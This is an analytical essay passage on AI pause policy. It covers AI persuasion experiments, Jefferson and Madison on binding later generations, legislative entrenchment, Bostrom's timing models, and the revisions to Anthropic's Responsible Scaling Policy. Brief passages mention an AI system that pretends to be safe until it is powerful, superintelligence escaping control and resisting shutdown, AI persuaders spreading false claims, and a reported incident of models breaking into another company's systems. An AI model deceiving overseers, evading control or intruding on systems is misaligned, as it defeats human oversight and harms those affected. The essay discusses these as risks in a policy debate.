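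In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

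The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, AI persuaded people more effectively than every group of humans:

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
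| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Models restricted to roughly human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell when they were false.

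The effect also carried over to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also no longer detected any effect on donations.

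These figures suggest that a campaign could swing a close vote on a pause. Of the participants who opposed a position and then discussed it with an AI model, 48 per cent ended up supporting it. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters want to lift the pause and a campaign reaches one voter in eight, all of them people who want to keep it. If 48 per cent of those people switched, support for lifting the pause would rise to 51 per cent. If the vote were held ten months later and most of them had switched back, the proposal to lift the pause would fail.

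A real campaign would find this harder, because the study's participants were paid volunteers and most voters won't spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot. But a campaign could keep talking to people until the vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last. A waiting period is therefore a good defence against a short burst of persuasion, but perhaps not against a campaign that continues throughout it.

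Officials shouldn't dismiss a majority just because AI helped to create it. A sound argument is still sound when a machine makes it, and the researchers note that AI could leave citizens better informed. But officials would have a case for requiring a second vote if a campaign had spread false claims on a large scale or concealed who was paying for it. They could look for false claims by checking a sample of the AI's conversations, as the researchers did with an automated system.

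Large-scale AI persuasion could also make later voters worse judges in Condorcet's sense. If millions of people got their information from a handful of models, their votes would be no more independent than those of people who follow eleven commentators. The companies that build the models could influence which positions the models' output supports, and a pause would restrict some of those companies.

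Waldron (2006) made his case against judicial review depend on four assumptions, one of them about democratic institutions, and treated cases outside them separately. His argument may therefore not apply when voters cannot find out what is true, because they lack the kind of democratic debate that makes a majority's decision worth respecting. But supporters of a pause could use the same AI models to get it adopted, and the earlier majority's decision would then deserve no more respect than the later one's.

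### When the binding majority is the frightened one

Polls are weak evidence that the public has already reached the sober judgement that premise 1 requires. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans backed waiting for proof of safety, but they could include both people who expect that proof next year and people who think no proof is possible. The wording also leaves out what people would give up and what China might do while they waited, and mentioning either could change the answers.

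Opinions about policy may also be easy to shift. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, even online workers with no training shifted people's opinions by almost five points in one conversation. If a majority still wanted a pause after months of hearing the case against it, that would be better evidence of a settled judgement than any single poll.

If a pause comes, it may follow an accident, when people are afraid. Fear can impair judgement as much as temptation does, so the majority that imposes the pause may be the one whose judgement is impaired. But alarm can also be a sign that people have started to pay attention. Which explanation is right depends partly on whether the accident is evidence of the danger that the pause addresses. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, is relevant to whether developers can control what they build. Fatal medical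 advice from a chatbot would be a reason to regulate medical chatbots, but it would be little evidence about superintelligence.

Some philosophers have considered using such moments deliberately. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that efforts to prevent AI accidents might increase the risk of human extinction, because fewer accidents would make the public complacent and less likely to support a ban on dangerous AI research. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban.

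Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late for anyone to respond. A dangerous system might also pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so there would be no warning.

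Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. If AI put many people out of work quickly, labour movements around the world might demand a ban. Gradual losses would not have this effect, because governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that it may make sense, in the short run, to speed up automation and oppose policies that would soften its effects. They write that "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian government or war.

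Even if the plan succeeded, it would not produce the judgement that premise 1 describes. The workers would be voting to protect their jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred say that the ban would protect humanity from extinction only "incidentally". If governments later guaranteed everyone a good income and most workers no longer minded AI doing their jobs, the workers might reasonably ask to end the ban. The organisers could not reply that society had bound itself because superintelligence was too dangerous, since most of the people who voted for the ban had not made that judgement.

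The plan may also depend on secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that some people would have to speed up automation while others organised the workers against it, and they concede that the plan could defeat itself if the public found out. If workers would have voted differently had they known that their allies helped put them out of work, they have been manipulated, just like voters misled by a dishonest AI campaign. Anyone who would set aside the later vote because of manipulation has to set aside the earlier one too.

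A waiting period can test for alarm as well as for temptation, but waiting before a pause carries a different risk. Developers would keep working while the public calmed down, and if they lost control of a system in that time, nobody might be able to undo it. After a serious accident, it could therefore be sensible to halt development immediately for a few months and hold a second vote on any longer pause once the alarm had passed. Society would lose a few months of development if that vote failed, but if it succeeded, supporters could say with much more confidence that the pause reflected a considered judgement.

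## How long one majority may bind the next

Suppose a society has held that second vote and a calm majority still wants the pause. The judgement is now a considered one, but both it and the people who made it will age. Thomas Jefferson thought he could calculate how long one majority's judgement may count against a later majority.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written from Paris in September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from a principle he considered self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. Usufruct is the right to use something without using it up, as a tenant may eat the apples but not cut down the orchard. If a man could charge his land with debts for generations to come, he would be spending what belonged to his successors. Jefferson thought the same was true of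 a nation's debts, and extended the point to its constitution and laws.

To find the limit, Jefferson imagined a generation all born on the same day, who came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he instead calculated how long it would take for half of the adults alive when a decision was made to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If that many people were born each year and died at those ages, a society would always have 348,417 adults. Half of those alive at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. To enforce a law for longer than that, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right".

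His method would give a longer term today. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and the number of births never changed, half of today's adults would be dead in 29.5 years. A ten-year pause would be well within that limit, but the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues envisage might not be.

Jefferson counted deaths among all adults, but most decisions have opponents. In the same imaginary society, one fifty-ninth of adults die each year and the same number of young people replace them. Suppose 60 per cent of adults vote for a pause, support is the same at every age, and nobody changes their mind. After about ten years, the surviving supporters are no longer a majority of adults, and the pause depends on people who never voted for it.

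| Share who voted for the pause | Years until surviving supporters are under half of all adults |
|---|---|
| 51% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 9.8 |
| 67% | 15.0 |
| 100% | 29.5 |

Jefferson argued that a later majority's power to repeal a law is no substitute for an expiry date, because the will of the majority is usually obstructed. He wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves, their representatives don't represent them equally, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts those councils. If two chambers of a legislature disagree about lifting a pause, the pause continues if ending it requires a repeal, but ends on schedule if it has an expiry date.

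### Madison's objections

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison called the idea a great one but doubted it. Jefferson had pointed out that factions can block the repeal of a law, and Madison noticed that the same factions could block its renewal if laws lapsed unless renewed. If an AI pause lapsed in this way, AI companies would need to win over only one chamber to end it, even if most voters still wanted it.

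Madison also expected trouble before each deadline. He argued that most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. A pause with a known end date would have a similar effect. Companies would buy land, chips and power supplies in time for the deadline, and a legislature that wanted to renew the pause would face the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's government after people have built houses on the floodplain.

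Madison's most important objection was that the living may own the earth in its natural state, but they owe something for the improvements that earlier people made. A nation may borrow to repel a conquest that would have harmed people for generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. As a test, he proposed that the debts one generation leaves to the next should not exceed the benefits it leaves them.

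If superintelligence would probably have escaped human control, a pause resembles the war debt. The later majority goes without cures and wealth, but it inherits a world that it still governs. If the danger was small, it has given up a great deal for very little. Madison's test therefore doesn't settle whether the later majority should keep the pause, because what it owes its predecessors depends on how great the danger was, and it may disagree with them about that.

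Madison's last argument was that people tacitly consent to established laws if they do not positively dissent. Without some such idea, he thought, even majority rule would not bind people who came of age after their society adopted it, and every law would need a unanimous vote whenever new members arrived. Tacit consent gives a pause some authority over people who inherit it and leave it alone. But a later majority that votes to lift the pause has positively dissented, so tacit consent cannot justify holding that majority to it.

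Madison did not reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He said he would have liked Americans to adopt it as a restraint against imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors, though he had little hope that they would.

### Self-government as keeping commitments

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld thinks Jefferson's mistake is more basic than the arithmetic. In *The Moment and the Millennium* (1998), he asks why Jefferson let a generation's laws bind it for 19 years at all. If a law may not bind people against their present will, it should lapse as soon as the majority changes its mind, even the next day. And if a generation has enough of a shared identity for its old decisions to bind it for 19 years, Jefferson needs to explain why a nation doesn't have enough for longer.

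Rubenfeld thinks nobody governs themselves purely by their present will. People act as parents, scholars or friends, and they keep commitments that they would not choose again every day. He thinks human freedom consists of living this way. In a later book, *Freedom and Time*, Rubenfeld (2001) applies the idea to nations and describes democracy as making lasting commitments and living up to them. The American commitments against slavery and to equal protection of the laws hold whether or not a majority supports them this year.

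If Rubenfeld is right, premise 5 looks stronger, because a society that keeps an unpopular pause may be governing itself rather than submitting to its ancestors. But he also says that people can break with their past and sometimes should, and Parfit's nobleman could reply that he is doing exactly that. We can't decide between the nobleman and his younger self without knowing when a break is justified, and the general value of commitment doesn't settle that.

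Rubenfeld's examples are also principles, while a pause is a means of honouring one. A nation might commit itself never to gamble with everyone's lives for profit, and then cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP to honour that commitment. If a later majority came to believe that larger runs were safe, it could lift the cap and claim to be keeping the commitment. His argument therefore gives the pause lasting authority only as long as people agree that it still serves its purpose.

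### Whether a legislature may entrench its own laws

American constitutional law is closer to Jefferson, since courts hold that one legislature may not bind its successors. If Congress enacted a pause and added that only two thirds of a later Congress could repeal it, a bare majority could still repeal it. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) reports that the Supreme Court treats this rule as an axiom, and argues for discarding it. Legislatures already control much of what happens after they leave office, for example by creating agencies and benefit programmes, and Posner and Vermeule think it is no worse to do so openly by entrenching a statute.

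*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is among the papers that defend the traditional rule that one legislature may not bind the next. Without the rule, a party that expected to lose the next election would have good reason to entrench its whole programme before it left office, and the winners would later do the same. After a few elections, voters could change little of the law by electing a new government.

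One remedy would be to require the same majority to adopt an entrenched law as to repeal it. A pause that only two thirds could lift would then need two thirds to adopt, so a narrow majority could not give itself more power than its successors have. The surviving supporters would also remain a majority for about 15 years instead of one. The remedy still favours whichever side acts first, since 40 per cent of a later legislature could keep the pause in force but could not have adopted it. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the underlying conflict as between stable law that people can rely on and the wishes of democratic majorities, and says that legal scholars have made little progress in resolving it.

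Posner and Vermeule's comparison implies that a majority can bind its successors without restricting repeal, which matters more for AI than the rule about repeal itself. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a two-thirds requirement, from functional entrenchment, in which a group uses other means to make its position hard to reverse, such as redrawing electoral districts, deciding who may vote, or moving a decision to a court or an international body. They call the case for policing only formal entrenchment "uneasy". A majority that lets companies build superintelligence could leave its successors with less to decide than any two-thirds rule would, even though it passes no law about repeal.

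### The argument from irreversibility

This suggests a defence of pausing that starts from Jefferson's side of the dispute:

- A. A later majority can lift a pause.
- B. If someone builds superintelligence, a later majority may be unable to undo it.
- C. A majority binds its successors more tightly when it does something they cannot undo.

Therefore, a majority that allows superintelligence binds its successors more tightly than a majority that pauses.

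The argument doesn't depend on premise 4 or premise 5. It doesn't require the earlier and later majorities to be the same people, or either to be wiser. It also answers the complaint that a pause restricts future voters, because the alternative restricts them more if the argument is right. It is probably the best argument for a pause that someone with Jefferson's views could accept, but each of its premises needs qualifying.

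### Pauses that never end

Some moratoriums on research have been short. In 1974 scientists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which they resumed within a few years under safety guidelines. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction three years later. A temporary moratorium can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months, but they never reopened, and the last German reactor closed in 2023.

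An AI pause could follow the German example for several reasons. Companies may never prove that a system is safe if a dangerous one could pass the same tests. The jump in capability at the end of the pause would also grow, so lifting the pause would look more frightening each year. And the pause would gain supporters who had no interest in the original danger, such as workers whose jobs it protected.

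Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists a "permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong, and suggests that present bias might produce one. He compares a society that keeps putting off the launch to a swimmer who means to swim but won't get into the cold water. The model from the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose a launch brings an expected loss of 40 that year and a gain of 60 the next, perhaps because a system might escape soon after its release while cures take time to reach patients. A society that gives later events half weight values next year's launch at 0.5 × (60 − 40) = +10 and plans to go ahead. When the year arrives, the launch is worth 0.5 × 60 − 40 = −10, so the society puts it off. It can do this every year, each time sincerely planning to launch the next.

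Present bias therefore pushes towards building AI if the benefits come before the danger, and against building it if the danger comes first. In the second case, a society has the swimmer's problem and would need a Ulysses contract to end its pause, with someone instructed to hold it to the launch date.

Bostrom adds that the same thing could happen even if nobody had present bias. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, waiting will suit them, and before that changes, a younger group with its own reasons to wait will take over. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most circumstances, but he worries about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The council in Scher and colleagues' agreement would be such a body.

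A ban can last for decades without binding a later majority. Many countries have long forbidden human cloning, but if most of their citizens still support the bans, no majority is being kept from what it wants. Premise A fails only if a majority wants to lift the pause and can't. This could happen because of a formal rule, because the officials who enforce the pause have become too powerful, or because the necessary skills and factories no longer exist. A German majority that wanted nuclear power back could legally restore it, but would have to wait years for reactors.

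The irreversibility argument for a pause is hard to combine with the self-binding argument. Self-binding requires a pause that is hard to lift, just as Odysseus needed tight ropes, but the irreversibility argument assumes that a later majority can lift it. Each device that makes a pause harder to lift makes that assumption less true. If no later majority could end the pause, its defenders could no longer say that they were leaving the decision to their successors.

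### People who die waiting

Even a pause that ends on time is irreversible for people who die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model has two options, launching immediately or never. He supposes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of disaster, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold is this high largely because of the 1,400-year figure,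 which nobody has shown to be achievable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

A pause is usually a choice between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom also considers how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In this model, waiting increases life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1 in 40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, each losing an 81 per cent chance of a very long life,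 which is a loss of about 2 points. Waiting has stopped paying for itself.

| Risk of disaster if launched now | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |

Bostrom adds that people may care less about distant years, or may value a tenth century of life less than a first, and that both of these favour somewhat longer delays. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He does not recommend a policy, because people could implement a pause badly.

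The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and says nothing about consent. He thinks few people, if asked, would risk extinction on anything like these terms for a life of a thousand years. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

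Bostrom restricts his analysis to existing people and leaves the interests of later generations for future work. This is a reasonable simplification for most questions about life expectancy, but a serious omission in a discussion of what one majority owes the next, because many members of the next majority have not been born. If superintelligence killed everyone, they would never be born, and Bostrom's model would not count this as a loss to them. By that standard, Jefferson's tenant could destroy the orchard as long as he expected to benefit.

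But if building superintelligence needs the consent of the people whose lives it risks, a pause arguably needs the consent of people who might die because of it. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. A healthy majority could vote for a pause that does it little harm but that some of these people would not survive. Those who died during the pause could not join a later majority to reverse it.

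So premise A is true of the people who outlive a pause. For those who don't, the pause may be as final as a disaster, if superintelligence would have arrived in time and saved them. A defender can reply that a disaster would be final for everyone and a delay only for some. That is a good reply if the risk is high, but it depends on how many people would be harmed and how likely the harm is, and no longer on whether each decision can be reversed.

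### What cannot be undone

Premise B is most plausible if superintelligence escapes human control, because a system that outperformed people at nearly everything could presumably stop them from switching it off. Even if people kept control, going back might be hard, because others could copy the system, rivals would have it too, and hospitals and power grids might soon depend on it.

Less capable systems are easier for later majorities to control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, and companies regularly retire old models. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, nobody can recall every copy, but governments can still deal with most of the harm people do with it. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which is above Scher and colleagues' ceiling, yet later majorities have kept their power to govern.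 The irreversibility argument therefore directly supports a ban on building superintelligence, but it supports a low ceiling on training only as a safety margin. Advocates of the low ceiling must show that nobody could reliably stop later, closer to the danger.

Premise C also needs a qualification, because an irreversible act binds successors in the objectionable sense only if it takes away choices they would want. Nobody could have uninvented the printing press, but it gave later majorities more choices. A superintelligence that cured diseases and obeyed elected governments might be just as irreversible and just as welcome. Madison would have counted it among the improvements for which the living owe something to the dead.

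The comparison therefore depends on probabilities. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence would escape control and the same chance that a pause would become permanent. Losing control would end all later self-government, while a permanent pause would deprive later majorities of one hugely important technology but leave them free to decide everything else. Building would then bind them more tightly. If the chance of losing control were one in ten thousand and the chance of a permanent pause were still one in ten, pausing might bind them more tightly.

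The argument also seems to restrict later majorities, which its supporters may not expect. If a later majority lifted the pause and built superintelligence, the majority after it could not undo that, so the later majority seems to have no more right to do it than the first had. The same reasoning applies to every majority, since each has successors. If no majority may ever take this step on its successors' behalf, the argument justifies a permanent ban, and premise A's assurance that somebody later could decide is empty.

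Irreversible decisions should be harder to make than reversible ones, but not impossible. A legislature might need only a simple majority to impose a pause or extend it briefly, but have to vote twice, with an election in between, before allowing anyone to build superintelligence. Voters who wanted to go ahead could still do so, after their opponents had a fair chance to persuade them.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

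A good way to test a principle about binding later majorities is to ask whether its supporters would accept it when their opponents used it. In 2025 the US Congress considered a restriction in the opposite direction from an AI pause. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technologies. A revised version in the Senate would have required states to comply with the ban to receive federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

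Later that year, supporters tried and failed to revive the idea in the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law to override such laws, which sent the dispute back to Congress in 2026. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state's laws, and a later president can revoke it.

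Jefferson's rule would allow both the ban and a federal law that stopped companies from training AI systems above a certain level for ten years, because each would last about half as long as his limit. The rule against legislative entrenchment would also allow both, because a later Congress could repeal either by an ordinary majority. It would forbid both if Congress tried to require a two-thirds vote for repeal. Either law would also prevent a majority in California or Texas from choosing differently while it was in force.

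Rubenfeld's view doesn't separate AI pauses from bans on state AI laws in principle either. A budget-bill clause that the Senate then rejected almost unanimously is a poor candidate for a lasting national commitment. But a pause that Congress adopted a week after an accident would be no better, and a ban on state laws that won large majorities in several elections might qualify.

The pause restricts companies, but it also restricts voters if it stops a later majority from allowing something it wants. The ban would have restricted voters by stopping states from regulating. It differs from the pause in an important way, because it would have put no federal rules in place of the states' rules and so left many decisions to companies, though a more careful version could include federal rules.

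A ban on state AI laws differs from a pause in that its effects may be irreversible, at least for some laws. If a state wanted to stop a company from building a system that might escape control, a ten-year ban on state laws could prevent it from acting until it was too late. After a ten-year pause, the company could still build the system in year eleven. But most state AI laws deal with matters such as faked images, hiring software and chatbots. If a ban on those laws turned out badly, people would suffer in the meantime, but a later majority could bring the laws back.

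Supporters of the ban can also claim irreversible losses. They might argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow AI down, so that patients would die waiting for treatments or China would gain a lead that the United States could never close. These claims may be exaggerated, but they have the same form as the argument for a pause, and one cannot dismiss them by saying that only disasters count. Judging them requires estimating how likely each loss is, how many people it would affect and whether later voters could repair it.

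A principle that permits a ten-year AI pause but forbids a ten-year ban on state AI laws has to rely on a judgement about the danger of AI, because majorities and time limits alone cannot justify treating them differently. Someone who relies on irreversibility should apply it consistently. They should accept that Congress may override state rules on hiring software for ten years, however unwise that might be, and object to a pause that later voters have no practical way to end.

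## Company pledges to pause and what became of them

No country has adopted an AI pause, so no later majority has tried to lift one. The closest case on record is a promise by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. A company differs from an electorate, but here too a later decision conflicted with an earlier one that people had thought was binding.

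### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's (2023) *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorts AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 is for systems that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, where models show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine provides. A model belongs at level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also belongs there if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

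Anthropic had to have some of each level's safeguards, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level, and others before anyone used the model. If tests showed a model getting close to the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock away the model's weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

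The tests were meant to give early warning. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective training compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model that reached the trigger point just after one test would still be below that level at the next. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

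In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) said that a pause would give the company a reason to solve its safety problems, because solving them would let it resume training. Anthropic also described the commitments as an early version that would almost certainly need correcting.

Anthropic's board could amend the policy only after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board did not need the Trust's consent. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI and better AI would help to stop it.

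### How the promise loosened

Anthropic widened this exception in version 2, from October 2024, so that it no longer required a rogue state. Mowshowitz quotes the new clause in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under it, the company might lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate it.

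In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to work out the tests for each level before it reached the one below. In May it first put its level 3 safeguards into effect, and decided that they need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. That may be correct, but a company would also be tempted to conclude this just as a demanding standard started to apply to it. Even so, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

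Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its level 3 safeguards, but strong protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation.

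Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead with them. The chief executive and another senior officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto it did not have over the policy itself.

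In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports, partly because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information.

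### When Anthropic would still pause

The remaining part of the promise is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
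| All competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the first promise, Anthropic may resume either because it has made its model safe or because a rival is catching up. In the second case, the danger is the same as before, and two companies are now close to it. This is like ordering the crew to untie Odysseus either once he is safe or as soon as they see another ship heading for the island.

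The appendix also leaves out the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a sentence about such cases. The wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the listed promises do not apply, which is a plan rather than a precommitment.

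Anthropic has also kept revising the threshold. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. By July, either the model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had to have roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic explained that the threshold would not be met if AI was doing much of the research but overall progress was no faster than before. It says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable. But a promise to pause at a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined, and the company that made the promise can change the definition.

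Not every revision weakened the policy. Since late April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

### The dispute about the mast

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, expected people to object that Anthropic was freeing itself from its commitments. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had always said so. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he says that getting careful companies to pause on their own was never one of the idea's main goals.

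Karnofsky's main argument is that hard commitments do harm when nobody can foresee what the right action will be. The next level was widely understood to require protection against theft by states, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could have achieved this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down so much that the effect was similar. Staff therefore had to choose between desperate projects that would probably fail and ordinary improvements that would not meet the standard. Anthropic would also have had to stop if it declared that a model was past the threshold, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it was not. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in, but he didn't want the pressure to continue.

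He also thinks the policy's designers were wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused when the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

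Critics reply that Anthropic's own employees had described the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast. Mowshowitz reprints an exchange in which a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had only described the conditions and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them.

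Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He thinks that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited as a result. Some safety researchers, for example, thought it acceptable for Anthropic to build such models only because it had promised to pause. Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific accounts of who made which plans because of the promise.

The 2023 policy partly supports each side. Karnofsky is right that the board could amend it, and anyone who read to the end could have known this. But in the same paragraph the company told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Someone who read that alongside a bolded commitment to pause could reasonably have expected the commitment to survive any changes to the details.

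It is fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise, or at least disappointed an expectation it had encouraged. But it did not break a Ulysses contract, because nobody had instructions to refuse Anthropic's board.

The policy was still a weak precommitment, since it made the later change slower and harder without preventing it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The company also lost trust, like Elster's smoker who tells his friends he is quitting and then keeps smoking.

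### What the policy lacked

Anthropic pledged to pause before it had a model that the pause would have stopped. It also described the trigger and the response in more detail than most proposals for a national pause do. But everyone with a say in whether to weaken the pledge belonged to the company or to a trust whose advice the board could ignore.

Karnofsky blames the distorted judgement he complains of on the commitment being too rigid, but another possible cause is that Anthropic had to judge for itself whether the commitment applied. Under Dutch law, neither a psychiatric patient nor the psychiatrist who wants to treat her decides whether her directive has come into force. If an independent body had tested Anthropic's models, the company's staff would still have hoped for a favourable answer, but they would not have given it themselves. The grey zone would have remained, because outsiders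 would have had the same inconclusive evidence.

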